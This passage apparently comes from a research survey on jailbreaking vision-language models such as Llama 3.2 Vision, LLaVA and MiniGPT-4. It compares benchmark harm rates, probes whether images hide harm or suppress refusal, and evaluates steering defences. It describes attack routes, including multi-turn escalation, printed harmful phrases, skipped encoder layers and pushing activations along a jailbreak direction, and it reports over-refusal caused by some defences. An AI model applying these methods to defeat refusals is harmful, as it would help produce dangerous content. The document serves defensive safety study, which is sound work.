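Llama had the lowest average of the open models by a wide margin, and it beat GPT-4o on two of the three kinds of input. The 4.4% for jailbreak images doesn't contradict the 65% that Rahmatullaev and colleagues reached, because they optimised their images on Llama, whereas MMDT uses the same fixed inputs for every model.

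Wang and colleagues found that printing harmful words in the image lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers to 3.5%, but their test also gave the request as text. In MMDT, the instruction was in the image, and a third of the answers were harmful. The two tests used different judges and requests, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction suggests that Llama's refusals are reliable when the frozen language model receives the harmful words as text and less reliable when the words come through the adapter.

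Jindal and Deshpande (2025), in *REVEAL*, ranked Llama much lower. They took pictures from the web, had GPT-4o write conversations around them on sexual content, violence and misinformation, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. Each of the roughly 950 conversations had five to seven user turns, which began harmlessly and grew gradually more harmful. Three safety experts checked a sample of the judgements and agreed well with GPT-4o.

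| Model | Harmful, single turn | Harmful, conversation | Refused, single turn | Refused, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 6.95% | 16.55% | 12.97% | 1.74% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 3.98% | 13.18% | 56.79% | 6.44% |
| Pixtral 12B | 10.11% | 10.62% | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 3.06% | 10.32% | 22.78% | 19.10% |
| GPT-4o | 4.80% | 6.33% | 3.88% | 0.92% |

Llama had the highest rate of harmful conversations. Part of the rise from single turns comes from the measure, which counts a conversation as harmful if any reply is. If six turns carried equal and independent risk, a rate of 16.55% per conversation would mean about 3% per turn, which is lower than Llama's single-turn rate. The early turns are harmless by design, so the risk in the last ones must be higher than 3%. The fall in refusals from 13% to under 2% is harder to explain by the measure, and it suggests that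 a gradual approach avoids many of Llama's refusals.

Judging by the six examples that Jindal and Deshpande print, many of the harmful replies were not failures to refuse. Four of the six are misinformation, including an invented incident with a teleprompter and an overstated health benefit of butter. A small model that makes things up will do badly in that category however well it refuses.

The two rankings have no open model in common besides Llama, so they conflict less than they seem to. MMDT compared Llama with LLaVA, CogVLM and two InternVL models, while REVEAL compared it with Pixtral, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision. Both included GPT-4o, and Llama's rate was 1.8 times GPT-4o's in MMDT, 1.4 times in REVEAL's single turns and 2.6 times in its conversations. Llama was safer than the older open models but less safe than GPT-4o, and it did worst in long conversations.

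Neither benchmark measures how much the image contributes to Llama's failures, because neither tested Llama on the same requests in text alone. Jindal and Deshpande ran a similar control only on GPT-4o, rewriting the conversations so that they no longer depended on a picture. GPT-4o's harmful rate fell from 6.33% to 4.49%, so the pictures accounted for only a modest part of its failures. They could account for a larger or smaller part of Llama's.

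### Features from inside the image encoder

One experiment shows that an unoptimised image signal can weaken Llama's refusals if it differs enough from the signals the model was trained on. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, paired harmless images with harmful text and took the image features from an intermediate layer of the vision encoder, skipping the later layers. The adapter had learned to work with fully processed features, and Bachu and colleagues argue that features from other layers are out-of-distribution inputs for the language model.

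On 100 such pairs, Llama's attack success rate depended strongly on the layer.

| Encoder layers used | Average attack success | Highest for any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 13.7% | 58% |
| Middle | 0.4% | 2% |
| Late | 1.3% | 4% |

When given image features from one early layer, Llama answered 58 of the 100 harmful requests. The image was harmless, nobody had optimized its pixels to produce this result, and the language weights were unchanged. This is the best support for the out-of-distribution view on Llama, and it shows that intact language weights don't guarantee refusals when the visual features are far from anything in training.

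The same table suggests that image features weaken refusals only when they are far from what the adapter normally receives. Llama was almost perfectly safe with features from late layers, which are closest to that normal input. Features from middle layers did no damage either, perhaps because Meta had trained the adapter on features from five intermediate layers as well as the last. Users of the normal software can't choose the encoder layer, so this failure matters for developers who want to save computation by skipping layers, and as evidence about how refusals fail.

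### What else differs between Llama and LLaVA

In tests by Wang and colleagues, images raised LLaVA's rate by 26 to 39.5 percentage points and lowered Llama's by 9 to 21. Comparing changes instead of raw rates accounts for the models' different starting points, but not for other differences that could affect how each model responds to an image, so the tests don't show that freezing caused Llama's better results.

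| | Llama 3.2 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3.1, with extensive safety training | Vicuna, with second-hand refusals |
| Weights during multimodal training | Frozen | Trained |
| Connection to the image | Cross-attention at many depths | Image tokens at the input |
| Vision encoder | Trained | Frozen |
| Captioned images in pre-training | About six billion | Several hundred thousand |
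| Safety data when training the vision parts | Yes | No known refusals of malicious prompts |

Any of the factors in the table could produce a difference in safety. The last is especially likely to, because VLGuard's safety examples were enough to reverse the effect of a white image on LLaVA-1.5. Even in the closest existing comparison, MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 shared a language model but had different adapters and training data.

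### An experiment that would isolate freezing

A controlled experiment would train four models from the same starting point: a chat model with strong refusals, a vision encoder and an adapter with the same initial weights. All four would see the same images in the same order. The language model would be frozen in two of them and trained in the other two, and one model in each pair would also be trained on safety examples with images.

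The controlled version could use most of the training recipe from Lee, Kim and colleagues. They trained with LLaVA's code and OpenAI's CLIP encoder, making one pass over the data in batches of 64 and saving the model every 400 steps. For safety, they then ran three passes of direct preference optimisation on two preference datasets, SafeRLHF, which is text-only, and SPA-VL, which includes images. The controlled version would need to leave out SafeRLHF, because text-only examples would help only the models with trained backbones.

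Each model would then receive several hundred harmful requests and matched harmless ones, alone, with a blank image and with ordinary photographs. The wording, template and judge would stay the same. If $\Delta$ is again the rise in attack success rate when an image is added, the effect of training the language model on that rise is

$$D = \Delta_{\text{trained}} - \Delta_{\text{frozen}},$$

calculated once for the models without safety data and once for those with it. A difference between the two values of $D$ would show whether safety data does more good when it can change the language model as well as the adapter. The text-only rates need reporting separately, because $\Delta$ leaves out any refusals that the trained model has lost in plain text.

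The four explanations, and the idea that adapters learn to favour compliance, predict different results for the models without safety data.

| Explanation | Frozen language model | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety forgetting | No loss of refusals with or without images | More harmful answers even in text alone |
| Images as a way to steer | Little consistent change with ordinary images | The same |
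| Images outside safety training | More harmful answers with any image, from early in training | The same |
| Unsafe language model | Harmful answers to the same requests with and without images | The same |
| Adapter learned to comply | Fewer refusals of harmful and harmless requests with images, growing as training continues | The same, possibly with losses in text |

The saved versions would help distinguish the third row from the last row. With a gated adapter, the researchers could track how refusals change as the gates open. They should also record refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant answers separately, since a frozen model may understand images less well.

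The number of requests needed is manageable. Suppose an image turns 8% of responses from safe to harmful and 2% from harmful to safe, a net rise of 6 points, as in MiniGPT-4. With 750 requests, the standard error of that rise is about 1.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 1.6 points. Variation between training runs would add to these errors, so each of the four models would need to be trained several times.

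A partial version of the experiment needs no training. Meta released both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 Vision. A researcher could take the pre-trained version, whose adapter had not yet been trained on safety data, and replace its language weights with those of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, as Meta did during development. Comparing this hybrid with the finished model would show how much the later training of the adapter and encoder contributes to Llama's refusals with images. The hybrid might answer clumsily, and the comparison could not separate the effect of the safety data from that of the rest of the later training. But if a blank image weakened the hybrid's refusals and strengthened the finished model's, freezing the language weights could not be what made Llama safer with images.

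## Whether the model misses the harm or sees it and does not refuse

Refusal rates measure how often an image gets a model to answer a harmful request, but not what goes wrong inside the model. In one of the two main accounts, the image stops the model from telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it does not refuse. In the other, the model still recognises the harm but answers anyway.

As D'Incà and colleagues note, earlier research on text-only models found that they encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Suppose a frozen network has one direction $u$ for harm and another, $r$, for refusal, and let $h$ again be the vector at the last position of the input. If the model misses the harm, the image $x$ lowers $u \cdot h(x,t)$ well below $u \cdot h(t)$, the value for text alone. If it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, $u \cdot h$ stays about the same while the refusal margin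 $r \cdot h$ drops below zero. Fixing the first problem requires an adapter that conveys harm better, whereas the second requires only a way to trigger a refusal that the model can already make.

### When the harm is in the image

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* presents the main argument that the model misses the harm. It analyzes the internals of LLaVA-1.5, whose language backbone is trained, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, whose backbone is frozen in the published version. The team took 160 harmful instructions from MM-SafetyBench, in which the text is harmless and the harmful content is in the image, and 160 ordinary instructions from LLaVA's training data. They paired each instruction with three kinds of image. They also made a text-only version by replacing every image with a caption written by the vision-language model itself.

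They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell harmful inputs from safe ones using the vector at the last position. In the middle layers of both models, the probe was right about 90% of the time with captions and about 65% with images. A probe trained on captions and tested on images labelled about 95% of the safe inputs and about 70% of the harmful ones as safe.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may have missed a distinction that was there. The image probe could easily have done so, since it had to learn 4,096 weights from 768 examples. The caption probe did well with just as few examples, however, so the gap between them probably reflects something about images. The result shows that the harm is hard to read at the last position, but the model may still represent it elsewhere.

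The same paper's results on MiniGPT-4 suggest that it has. One of the defences it tested, ECSO, replaces the image with the model's own caption. The team's own method, ShiftDC, keeps the image but corrects the internal vectors. Let $h_{\text{cap}}$ be the last-position vector with the caption, and let $\hat{s}$ be the unit vector pointing from the average harmful text to the average harmless text. ShiftDC computes

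$$h^* = h - \big[(h - h_{\text{cap}}) \cdot \hat{s}\big]\,\hat{s}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\hat{s}$ gives $h^* \cdot \hat{s} = h_{\text{cap}} \cdot \hat{s}$, so the model's harm reading becomes the one it would have had from the caption, and everything else about the image stays the same. The table gives the share of MiniGPT-4's answers without a refusal phrase, averaged over the eight benchmark categories that involve clear harm.

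| Image | No defence | Caption instead of image | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 21.0% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| Printed phrase | 56.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Both | 56.8% | 25.1% | 11.0% |

When the image contained a printed phrase, replacing the image with MiniGPT-4's own caption cut the rate from 56.9% to 17.4%. The adapter must have passed on enough of the phrase for the frozen language model to write it down, and once the phrase was in the text, the model usually refused. The model therefore failed mainly because the harmful content had little effect on its decision when it went straight to an answer, not because it couldn't read the image.

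The paper judged answers by searching for refusal phrases. This measures harm poorly, but it is a reasonable way to measure refusal, which is the question here. A bigger problem is that the paper's text-only rates for Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5 are identical in many categories, although the two use different language models. At least one column is probably a copying error, so the MiniGPT-4 figures should be read with some caution too.

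Llama 3.2 Vision, the other frozen model with internal evidence, shows a similar pattern. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's last-position vectors for pairs of inputs. With text alone, the vectors for a harmful and a harmless request were less similar than those for two harmless requests, starting around layer 9 and most clearly near layer 20. When the text was harmless and the picture harmful, this difference did not appear in layers 9 to 20. Average similarity is a coarse measure, but the result agrees with the probe on MiniGPT-4, where harm shown in a picture was also barely detectable in the layers that respond to harm stated in text.

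A possible reason is that the model gives too little attention to the harmful part of the image. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured attention in the layers most involved in refusing. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention that went to text, while harmful parts of the image received 2.98% of the attention that went to the image.

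Those two shares aren't directly comparable. If a model spread its attention evenly, one harmful word in a ten-word request would get 10%, and an object covering 3% of a picture would get 3%. Without the token counts for both, we can't tell whether 2.98% is less or more than an even share.

Xiao and colleagues also read 200 failed answers from Qwen3-VL. In 37% the model seemed to ignore the risky element. In the other 63% it responded to that element without raising any safety concern, as when it identified a firearm in the picture and went on to give general advice about swapping its parts. So even in a study that stresses weak attention, most failures came after the model had noticed the object. The models in this study, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3, InternVL2 and LLaVA-OneVision, all have trained backbones. (The paper does describe its backbone as frozen, but this means only that the proposed defence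 changes no weights.)

### When the harm is in the text

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that experiments like these can't support a general claim that models miss the harm. One reason is that moving the harm into the picture also changes the wording. Another is that a picture can show a bomb but can't easily show fraud or a breach of privacy, so the model may not know what the user wants. The researchers therefore kept the harmful request in the text and added an image.

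Wei and colleagues mainly studied LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V and InternVL-Chat-19B. The first two have trained backbones, but they don't report how the language model in the third was trained. They sorted 7,290 harmful inputs by whether the model refused or complied, and added 3,000 harmless inputs. A linear probe separated the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. They conclude that a jailbroken model is in a distinct state, in which it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse.

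The separation alone doesn't establish this. Near the end of the network, the last-position vector determines the first word of the answer, so refusals and compliant answers must differ there. The gap between harmless requests and harmful requests that the model answered is more relevant. But the harmless inputs came from LLaVA's training data, and the harmful ones came from two safety benchmarks full of generated pictures and printed words, so a probe could tell them apart by style. Guo and colleagues used the same images for harmful and harmless instructions and found much less separation, but they averaged over image tokens, which would have hidden some of it.

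The other main evidence is that a substantial fraction of the harmful answers included warnings about illegality, ethics or risk, which a model would be unlikely to write if it had missed the harm. However, Wei and colleagues counted warnings by matching phrases, and their list includes general phrases such as "it is essential to". In the example they print, that phrase introduces advice on avoiding detection, and the real warning comes at the end.

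A model that adds a warning at the end of a harmful answer has already read its own text, and may have recognised the harm only then. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) call this delayed safety awareness in *The Safety Reminder*. They recorded where refusals and similar signals appeared in answers from two models. The longer the answers they allowed, the more these signals clustered toward the end. A late warning shows that the model can recognise the harm, but not that it had done so when it began to answer.

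The most informative part of the study by Wei and colleagues is a set of interventions. At each layer, they averaged the last-position vectors of jailbroken inputs, $\mu_{\text{jail}}$, and of refused ones, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The jailbreak direction is the unit vector from the second to the first:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

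For a request $t$ with image $x$, they then measured how far the image moves the model along this direction,

$$s = \big[h(x,t) - h(t)\big] \cdot d,$$

and subtracted that movement if it made up more than a fifth of the total shift:

$$h^* = h(x,t) - s\,d.$$

The corrected vector has the same position along $d$ as the text-only vector, since $h^* \cdot d = h(t) \cdot d$. Fifty jailbroken and fifty refused inputs were enough to estimate $d$. The next table shows the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 for harmful requests paired with a related picture and printed keywords.

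| Share of the movement removed | HADES requests | MM-SafetyBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Half | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| Four fifths | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| All | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Same amount along a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The researchers also did the reverse, taking inputs that LLaVA had refused and pushing them along $d$ by about as much as a typical successful jailbreak does. This turned 79.9% of them into jailbreaks, while an equal push in a random direction turned 1.6%. A direction estimated from one kind of harm, such as financial harm, worked nearly as well on the other four kinds as the general direction did. The direction therefore controls refusal in LLaVA and isn't specific to one kind of harm.

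Controlling refusal with $d$ does not show that the model recognizes the harm. The direction runs from refusing to complying, so moving a model back along it should produce refusals whatever made the model comply, including failure to notice the harm. Wei and colleagues also found that images barely moved harmless requests along $d$. The missed-harm account predicts this too, because harmless requests start on the complying side and have no room to move further toward it.

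Comparing two corrections separates the accounts better. Wei and colleagues tested ShiftDC, which restores the harm reading, and their own method, which restores the refusal reading, on the same requests. ShiftDC lowered LLaVA's rate on HADES only from 84.9% to 72.9%, which suggests that the harm reading wasn't the main problem. But it lowered ShareGPT4V's rate from 71.7% to 26.5%, so restoring the harm reading brought back most of the refusals there. The refusal correction lowered that rate to 2.1%. The evidence favours the view that LLaVA sees the harm and does not refuse, but is consistent with both accounts for ShareGPT4V.

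It is safer to assume that the method applies to frozen models than that the finding does. A frozen chat model still refuses some requests and answers others, so researchers could estimate its jailbreak direction in the same way. Whether ordinary images move the model along that direction depends on the adapter. Wang and colleagues found that every kind of ordinary image they tested lowered Llama 3.2 Vision's rate of harmful answers, so the average movement in that model should be toward refusal. In MiniGPT-4, a blank image should produce a small movement toward compliance and a harmful photograph a larger one. Wei and colleagues already found this pattern in LLaVA, where the movement along $d$ grew as they removed noise from a harmful picture.

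### Following a hazard through the network

The two accounts can both be true because they mostly concern different inputs. When the text states the harm, the language model receives it as words, the form its safety training covered, and the question is whether the image interferes with the refusal. When only the image shows the harm, information about it must first reach the stage of processing that determines the answer, and it can be lost before then.

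Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built pairs of inputs that differ in one small detail and have opposite safety labels. In 57 pairs the detail is a word, such as whether someone asks about standing "behind" or "beyond" the railing at a cliff edge. In 60 pairs it is a small region of the picture, such as a traffic light changed to red. Each model had to say whether the text and picture together were safe. A separate yes/no question about each picture tested whether the model could see the detail.

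Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B judged 78 unsafe pictures to be safe. In 61 of those cases, the model answered the question about the detail correctly. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, but in 54 cases the model was right about both the safe and the unsafe picture, and guessing would get both right in only about 20 of the 78. Most of the failures therefore happened after the model had seen the hazard.

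To find where the verdict forms, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on the unsafe input, replaced the vectors at some positions with those from the safe input, and measured how much of the safe verdict came back. If the model gives the answer "safe" a probability $P_s$ on the safe input, $P_u$ on the unsafe one and $\tilde{P}$ after the replacement, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{\tilde{P} - P_u}{P_s - P_u}.$$

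Patching the changed word or region restored much of the verdict in early layers, and patching the text after it did so in middle layers. Patching the last position alone had almost no effect until a layer 54% to 70% of the way through the network, but from that layer on it restored 91% to 96% of the verdict. The effects of a changed word and a changed picture reached the last position at almost the same depth and moved the activation there in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.92).

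When a model saw a hazard but missed its significance, the safety signal was mostly lost between the image and the text after it. The vectors at the edited region of the image moved as far toward "unsafe" as in correctly judged pairs, but the vectors at the text moved only 9% to 20% as far. When the question was only whether the light was red, the movement at the same text was 75% to 85% as large as in correctly judged pairs. The model could carry the detail from the image to the text when asked about it directly, but mostly failed to when asked about safety.

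Attention from that text to the edited region was also weaker than in successful cases, even after the researchers allowed for the region's size. This fairer measure supports the claim by Xiao and colleagues about weak attention. To fix the problem, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues strengthened the text's attention to the image tokens that pushed it most toward "unsafe". This recovered 32 of 59 hazards that the models had seen but not flagged, while the best alternative recovered 18. The number of correctly judged picture pairs rose from 66 to 93 out of 180. A pair counts only if the model still calls the safe picture safe, so the gain can't come from calling pictures unsafe indiscriminately.

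These results explain how a probe at the last position can fail to detect harm that the model can describe. Information about the harm is present at the image's positions but doesn't reach the last position, where the decision forms. This supports the missed-harm account for hazards in pictures, provided "missed" means that the harm doesn't inform the decision, not that the model fails to perceive it.

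These results are weaker evidence on whether models recognize harm but fail to refuse, because the models judged safety instead of answering requests. A model could correctly call a request unsafe and then carry it out, and this test would still count that as a success. Pushing the vectors toward "unsafe" did make ordinary answers more likely to warn of a risk, raising the rate from 42–53% to 60–82%. But an answer can warn of a risk without refusing the request, as LLaVA's jailbroken answers show.

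None of the eight models in the study is known to have a frozen backbone, and frozen designs differ in how they handle the step where hazards were lost. A hazard could be lost at that step in either MiniGPT-4 or Llama 3.2 Vision. In MiniGPT-4, a better adapter could help only by changing the image tokens, because the frozen language model processes them with its own attention. In Llama 3.2 Vision, a better adapter could also change how the text attends to the image.

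### Refusals without new weights

If the ability to refuse is intact, it should be possible to restore refusals without changing any of the language model's weights. ShiftDC did this on MiniGPT-4, and the model's false alarms rose by at most 0.7 percentage points when it was asked whether ordinary harmless requests were harmful. But those requests came from standard tests of visual skill, and requests that only sound dangerous would be a harder test.

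Li and colleagues ran the most direct test on a frozen model with extensive safety training. They optimised blocks of numbers, called security tensors, and added them to every input. One version consists of 300 extra vectors placed before the request, as in prompt tuning. The other is a fixed pattern added to the pixels of every image, as in the attack by Qi and colleagues, but optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests rather than comply with them.

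Each version's training set had 1,000 inputs. Of these, 400 paired a harmful picture with a harmless-looking question, and the target was a refusal. Another 400 paired a harmless picture with an almost identically worded question, and the target was the model's original answer. The last 200 were ordinary harmless inputs. The test used harmful inputs from VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, plus 400 harmless requests.

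D'Incà and colleagues took a different route, called MARS, which needs no harmful pictures. They computed a refusal direction $\hat{d}_r$ from text alone, as the difference between requests a model refuses and requests it accepts. For an image input, they subtracted the average vector $\mu$ for plain coloured pictures. If what remained leaned toward refusal, they pushed the model's vector further in that direction:

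$$h^* = h + \alpha \max\!\big(0,\, (h - \mu)\cdot \hat{d}_r\big)\,\hat{d}_r.$$

The method sets $\alpha$ so that the length of the push equals the distance from $h - \mu$ to the nearer of two averages, one for text requests the model accepts and one for those it refuses. The lean toward refusal therefore determines whether there is a push, but not its length. The researchers then asked models to describe safe and unsafe pictures.

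| Method | Model | Backbone | Harmful inputs refused | Harmless inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security tensor, extra vectors | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Frozen | 24.8% → 81.9% | 0.25% → 0.50% |
| Security tensor, pixels | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Frozen | 24.8% → 84.2% | 0.25% → 7.75% |
| Security tensor, extra vectors | LLaVA-1.5 | Trained | 7.7% → 52.0% | 0% → 1.5% |
| Security tensor, pixels | LLaVA-1.5 | Trained | 7.7% → 49.5% | 0% → 6.25% |
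| MARS | Qwen3-VL 8B | Trained | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| MARS | InternVL 3.5 8B | Trained | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| MARS | Gemma 3 4B | Trained | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |

The extra vectors more than tripled Llama's refusals of harmful inputs and added one refusal among the 400 harmless requests. The pixel pattern did slightly better on harmful inputs but caused 30 more refusals of harmless requests, and it lowered Llama's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, from 51.3 to 47.4. MARS left accuracy on two sets of difficult visual questions nearly unchanged in four of its five models. On the fifth, Qwen3.5, accuracy on one set fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, so these methods can make a model less capable as well as more likely to refuse harmless requests.

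Li and colleagues also tried AdaShield, a defence that adds a safety instruction in ordinary words. Llama then refused 75.6% of the harmful inputs, but also 37.3% of the harmless ones. This is close to the simple test of adding a firm instruction to the prompt, and it confirms that a frozen Llama can produce most of the missing refusals without any training. It does so mainly by becoming stricter. The separation $d'$ between harmful and harmless inputs fell from about 2.1 to 1.0 with the written instruction. With the trained extra vectors it rose to about 3.5. (Values based on one or two refusals out of 400 are rough, but the difference is large.)

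*The Safety Reminder* intervenes later, while the model is writing. Tang and colleagues trained a short block of vectors that can be inserted after the beginning of a harmful answer to make the model refuse. Every few words, a small classifier checks the model's internal state and inserts the block if the answer seems harmful. They report that this significantly reduced successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen2-VL with little loss of ability. All three have trained backbones, but a frozen model also generates each word from the earlier ones, so inserting the block at the right time could plausibly work there too.

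### Ruling out a newly installed refusal

An added input could also teach a model something new. If the security tensors had only taught Llama to refuse questions that resembled those in their training data, refusals would rise, but the increase would not be evidence about the safety training of Llama 3.1.

Li and colleagues showed that this can happen. When they left harmless questions worded like harmful ones out of training, the tensors made Llama refuse 91% to 93% of those questions and 15% to 20% of ordinary harmless requests, but only 51% to 59% of requests involving unfamiliar kinds of harm. Llama was following a crude rule about wording. Including the look-alike questions in training penalises that rule, because the wording no longer predicts whether the target is a refusal.

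The second control is the range of harms. The harmful training pictures showed only blood, insulting gestures, guns and pornography. On inputs about privacy, which were not in the training data, the extra vectors raised Llama's refusals from 34.8% to 92.7%. Refusals also rose from 29.5% to 78.9% on political topics and from 24.8% to 69.8% on racial topics. A rule about four kinds of picture would not extend this far, so the vectors must use a broader concept of harm that the model had already learned.

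Li and colleagues report that the tensors changed Llama's response to harmful inputs mainly in layers 9 to 20, where Llama also distinguishes harmful text. This third piece of evidence is suggestive but weaker, because a newly learned refusal would probably have to pass through the middle layers too.

MARS has a different safeguard. Its refusal direction comes entirely from text, so it can't contain a rule about pictures, and it steers the model toward refusal only if the model's own vector already leans that way. The model itself must therefore supply most of the distinction between safe and unsafe pictures. This is good evidence that these models register harm in images without acting on it, which supports the second account even for the kind of input the first account describes. The result depends on subtracting the average for plain pictures. Without that step, one model, Molmo2, refused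 99.2% of the safe pictures, as would be expected if the method were installing refusal rather than using the model's own distinction.

The Safety Reminder has weaker controls on this point. Tang and colleagues also trained the inserted block on harmless answers so that the model would continue them normally. But they found that the first word after the block often led to a refusal whether or not the request was harmful, so they added the classifier. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may be responsible for some of the recognition attributed to the model.

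Theory also favours the view that refusals from a frozen backbone are restored rather than newly taught. In experiments on small networks, Petrov and colleagues found that tuned prefixes could bring out skills a network already had but often failed to teach it new ones. However, refusing is easy to bring out even without safety training, because a language model trained on enough text can already write an apology.

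It is unclear which version of Llama 3.2 Vision Li and colleagues used. They cite the pre-trained version, whose language model had not been through safety training, but they describe their model as strongly safe on text, so they probably used the instruction-tuned version. If they used the pre-trained one, the tensors added refusals that the model had never learned. Training the same 300 vectors on both versions would show whether the refusals depend on earlier safety training. If the pre-trained version learned to refuse unfamiliar harms just as well, Llama's refusals with the tensors would not be evidence that its safety training had survived the addition of images.
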